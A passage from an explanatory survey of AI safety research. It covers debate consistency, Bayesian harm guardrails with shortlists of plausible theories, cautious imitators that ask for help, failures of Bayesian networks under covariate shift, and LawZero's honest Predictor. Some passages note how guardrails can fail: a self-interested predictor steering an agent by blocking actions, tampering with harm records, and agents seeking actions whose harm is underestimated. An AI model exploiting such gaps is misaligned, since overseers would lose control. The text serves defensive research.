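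A model can also contradict itself across separate debates. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without claiming to know whether the economics is right. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to prices), and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and give each of them the answer about supply that supports its recommendation. Within a single debate, an opponent could expose the contradiction by asking about supply. Hubinger suggests also letting the opponent point out what the same model would have said in a different debate. He concedes that this fails if the inconsistency involves too many statements to show to a person. His method would need every debate to have a short summary, a requirement he considers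 very similar to the $n$-way assumption.

Shah worried that if the assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually find an argument that exploits the difference. Among other things, he suggested increasing $n$ as models become more capable. Irving disagreed that a more intelligent model must always find such an argument. Computers round off numbers when they calculate, but for some calculations the rounding error provably stays within a limit, however cleverly the input is chosen. Similarly, people could allow a margin for error in the probabilities if they understood how the assumption fails and therefore how large the margin has to be. Nobody has worked this out, and Irving said he wasn't sure learning the prior would work.

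In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two ways forward if people can understand a model's statistical knowledge only by simplifying it. The simplified probabilities might be close enough to what the model has learned that the difference falls within the safety margin. Otherwise, people would need a way to make the model act only on the part of its knowledge that they can interpret.

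## Systems that compute with an explicit prior

In imitative generalisation, people judge how plausible each candidate $Z$ is. In a second family of remedies, a machine computes plausibility instead, by updating an explicit prior over theories of the world on the data. When plausible theories disagree about whether an action is safe, the machine treats the disagreement as a warning.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system of this kind called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and allowing the action only if that probability is low enough. Bengio and colleagues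 offer the proposal partly as an answer to Goodhart's law, since a system that stays uncertain about what people want can avoid straying far from cases where a measure is known to track the goal.

A natural prior favours theories with short programs, as Solomonoff induction does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give this example in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), and suggest allowing only fast programs so that a computer can run the method. They see no clear way to choose the programming language. The guarantees below hold for any prior that gives the true theory a probability above zero.

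### When a plausible theory predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of such a guardrail. It considers a set of competing theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm is dangerous if only a minority, including the correct one, predict harm. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but then a single implausible theory can block any action. The proposed rules therefore use the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough.

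Their simpler rule is for IID data. Let $H$ be the event that harm occurs, $x$ the situation and the proposed action, and $\tau^*$ the true theory. The rule picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau)$, a theory that is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming, and blocks the action if $\tilde\tau$ gives harm too high a probability. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and stays there. From then on,

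$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\frac{P(\tilde\tau\mid D)}{P(\tau^*\mid D)}\,P(H\mid x,\tilde\tau)\;\le\;P(H\mid x,\tilde\tau).$$

The first step holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product, and the second because no theory is more probable than $\tau^*$. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely IID. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a shortlist of theories. A theory is on the shortlist if its posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior probability of all theories that are at least as probable, itself included. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory on the shortlist gives harm too high a probability. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays on the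 shortlist, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability given by any theory on it. This holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$.

### Three theories of a chemical plant

In an invented example of this caution's drawback, an AI system proposes three ways to run a chemical plant whose owners will accept a 5% chance of an accident. Theories A, B and C started out equally likely and now have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%.

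| Proposal | Benefit | Harm if A is true | Harm if B is true | Harm if C is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current settings | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Raise the pressure | 5 | 1% | 2% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Use a new catalyst | 10 | 1% | 40% | 1% | 4.5% |

Judged by the average, all three proposals pass, including a catalyst that is very dangerous if B is true. The shortlist gives different answers depending on $\alpha$:

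| $\alpha$ | Theories on the shortlist | Guaranteed chance that the true theory always stays on it | Blocked | Largest benefit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 40% | Nothing | 10 |
| 0.015 | A, B | 95.5% | Catalyst | 5 |
| 0.003 | A, B, C | 99.1% | Catalyst and pressure | 1 |

If A is true, the strictest setting gives up nine tenths of the possible benefit to avoid a 1% risk. If C is true, the middle setting allows the pressure proposal, which causes an accident 60% of the time. The rule for IID data also allows this proposal, because A's product for it (0.9%) is larger than C's (0.6%). That rule's guarantee doesn't apply yet, because C is not the most probable theory.

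A prior over programs can require much more caution. If the true theory is 30 bits long, its prior weight is about one in a billion, and a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about $5\times10^{-11}$. Nearly any theory that fits the data can then block an action.

The shortlist offers some protection against predictors with aims of their own. As long as the true theory is on the shortlist, such a predictor can't get a dangerous action approved by giving a low estimate of harm, because only the highest estimate counts. It could still block harmless actions, and perhaps steer the agent by blocking all actions except those that serve its aims.

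A similar protection applies when the records of harm are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody *records* harm. They make the same predictions until the recording fails, so no earlier data can distinguish them, and after a failure the data favour the wrong one. This is Christiano's problem of the intended and instrumental policies again. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to be on the shortlist until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

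### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. The machine explodes if a single payment is too large, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. The agent gives all 1,024 possible lists equal probability at the start, learns from each payment, and has at most 25 pulls per episode. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

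When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the shortlist rule rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the rule rejected few levers and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate of harm, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. The rule for IID data, whose assumptions the experiment violates, was about as restrictive as the shortlist rule with a low $\alpha$.

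The average was bound to be hard to beat here, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Averaging over a posterior works well when the prior is right, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse. The experiment doesn't test a wrong prior, the case where one would expect the benefits of using the highest estimate to outweigh its drawbacks.

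It does show how far the guarantee is from a practical setting. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail, the highest estimate on the shortlist was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But when $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the risk of the levers that mattered most, those with a true risk of 50%.

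Bengio and colleagues list several problems that must be solved before these bounds can be used in a working guardrail. Nobody knows how to limit excessive caution, or how to compute the posterior for realistic theories. Finding the most alarming plausible theory requires a search before each action. If a network estimates the harm, the agent may also learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates, as in the example of the 2,000 worthless plans.

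### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the same shortlist to imitate a person safely. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the shortlist assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed a similar pessimistic imitator for KL penalties.

Suppose that three hypotheses assign probabilities of 70%, 60% and 10% to the person turning left, and that the person otherwise turns right. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it, so it turns left 10% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the person for help the remaining 60%. If the first hypothesis is true, the person turns right 30% of the time when asked, so the total probability of a right turn is $0.3+0.6\times0.3$, or 48%.

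If the true hypothesis is on the shortlist and the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the person in charge. An action the person would never take still has probability zero. But the factors multiply over time, so asking with a probability of 1% at each of 1,000 steps could make a particular course of events up to $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. The method therefore depends on the questions becoming rare.

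Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the hypothesis that describes the person correctly, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so the probability of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the correct hypothesis always stays on the shortlist. When it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the person's, and events that would be sufficiently unlikely if the person were acting are also unlikely when the imitator acts. This last result requires the surroundings to respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

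Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues don't assume this, and they allow the behaviour of the person being imitated to depend on everything that has happened so far. But one of the hypotheses must describe the person *exactly*, which they accept is often unrealistic. Someone also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how to estimate $w$.

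In their toy example, the imitator takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right pattern. There are 531,441 hypotheses about the agent. At one point, hypotheses on the shortlist gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit.

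This is far better than the theorem guarantees. With the example's $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ and a uniform prior, the right-hand side of the inequality is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the inequality doesn't constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The bound on unlikely events is just as loose. With two actions, two equally likely hypotheses and $\alpha=0.005$, the bound after a single step is below 1 only for events that the person would cause with a probability below about $10^{-428}$. The theorems show that an imitator can be safe in this sense without ever starting again, but they don't provide a useful estimate of how many questions to expect.

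### Weights on pixels that were always black

The travel agent's imitator had a sensible list of hypotheses. In a Bayesian neural network, the hypotheses are settings of the weights, and the prior is usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The network predicts by averaging over the posterior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that this averaging can produce very bad predictions outside the training distribution. The paper compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs a lot of computation but gets close to the true posterior, with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable setting.

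In one comparison from earlier work by Izmailov and others, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on normal photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, it scored 44% and the ordinary network 69%. They found similar failures with other kinds of damage. They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, where the Bayesian versions did almost 20 points worse than the ordinary ones.

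They trace much of this to inputs that never vary in training. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the data carry no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero, but the Bayesian network draws them at random from the bell curve.

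This matters only when a test image has specks in its corners. If 100 dead pixels take the value 0.3 and their weights have a standard deviation of 1, together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to the input of each unit in the next layer. In the ordinary network, they add nothing. Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the error, because the units replace negative inputs with zero, so only the positive errors get through.

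The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, such as the difference between shape and snow in the husky data. The two-weight model is linear, so its posterior average gives the same prediction as its most probable weights. In a network with several layers, these two predictions can be very different.

Izmailov and colleagues repair the prior by matching it to the inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the new prior for the weights in the first layer is

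$$\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In directions in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights on dead pixels stay close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on damaged images, and competitive with groups of ordinary networks. It did not solve the problem completely. On photographs with altered contrast, for example, the Bayesian network still did worse than ordinary training. The experiments also used small networks, because the sampling took hours on eight powerful processors even for those.

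The repair assumes that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. This is sensible for specks in a corner but not for a husky on grass. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the two-weight model would still give that husky a score of 0.5, but the standard deviation would be about 0.007 instead of about 0.7 under the original prior, so users would lose the warning that the score is unreliable. Both priors are explicit, but people can't see what either one implies about dogs just from its formula over weights.

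### When a network approximates the posterior

A prior over readable theories would be easier to judge than one over weights, but nobody can compute its posterior exactly for anything as complex as the real world. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan to train a network to estimate it. Their 2025 proposal relies on a training objective with a single best solution, the true posterior, which a network should approach with more computing power. Any actual network only approximates that solution. It has trained on only some of the questions people could ask, and its errors on the rest depend on its own implicit prior.

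LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, addressed part of this problem in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Before training, another process rewrites most text as a record that someone said it. For example, "X is true" becomes "A wrote that X is true", and the truth of X becomes one possible explanation for why A wrote it. When asked about X, the Predictor should then give its own estimate instead of imitating what people say. The paper sets out requirements for this rewriting but no finished algorithm.

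Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The aim is that it should have no reason to steer events. A guardrail also withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. The remaining worry is that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem bounds the probability of this:

$$\Pr[\text{dangerous}]\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

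Randomly initialised Predictors with similar training losses form a band. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can increase the dangerous fraction of a band.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the fraction $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If it took 20 false assurances of safety, and a random Predictor gave each one independently with a probability of 10%, the fraction would be $10^{-20}$. Even if training multiplied that by a billion, the bound would be only $10^{-11}$. But if all 20 errors came from one shared mistake, the fraction would be 10%, and a tenfold increase from training would make the bound useless by raising it to 100%.

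Whether errors are coordinated in this way depends on the network's implicit prior, since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a property of randomly initialised networks. In the emergent misalignment experiments, narrow training changed answers on many subjects at once, apparently through a shared internal direction. Those models had learned from bad examples, so they aren't a direct test of the Predictor, but they show that one change can coordinate many errors. The theorem also assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is limited. Bengio and colleagues find this plausible because training never rewards harmful consequences, though they allow for accidental correlations.

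LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper's theorem measures harm by the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data and the prior don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

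### Putting a chosen prior into a network

Another approach is to change the network's implicit prior to match an explicit one. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with a prior that favours formal languages with short definitions. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule. They drew thousands of languages from the prior and trained a copy of the network on a few strings from each. After each language, they adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. The resulting network learned formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian model does. It could also learn from ordinary English text, on which Bayesian models are usually impractical, and it handled recursion (phrases nested inside phrases) better than a standard network.

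*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this procedure provides good starting weights and not a prior. When the network learns a new language, it trains on the usual objective, which has no term for how plausible a rule is. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network fit the training strings better and new strings worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

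Well and colleagues also tested a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 a's, the Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which works for any length. The network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, or 45 after 100,000 examples. The original evaluation did not reveal this difference because it used the 25 most common strings, many of which are usually in the training data. They ran these tests on one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had released, but expect the others to behave similarly.

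Starting weights can still act as part of a prior, as they did in the two-weight model. Well and colleagues reply that researchers have proved this connection only for simple cases such as linear regression, and that nothing ensures the prior in the starting weights matches the one over formal languages. The result also depends on when training stops, which the Bayesian model does not specify.
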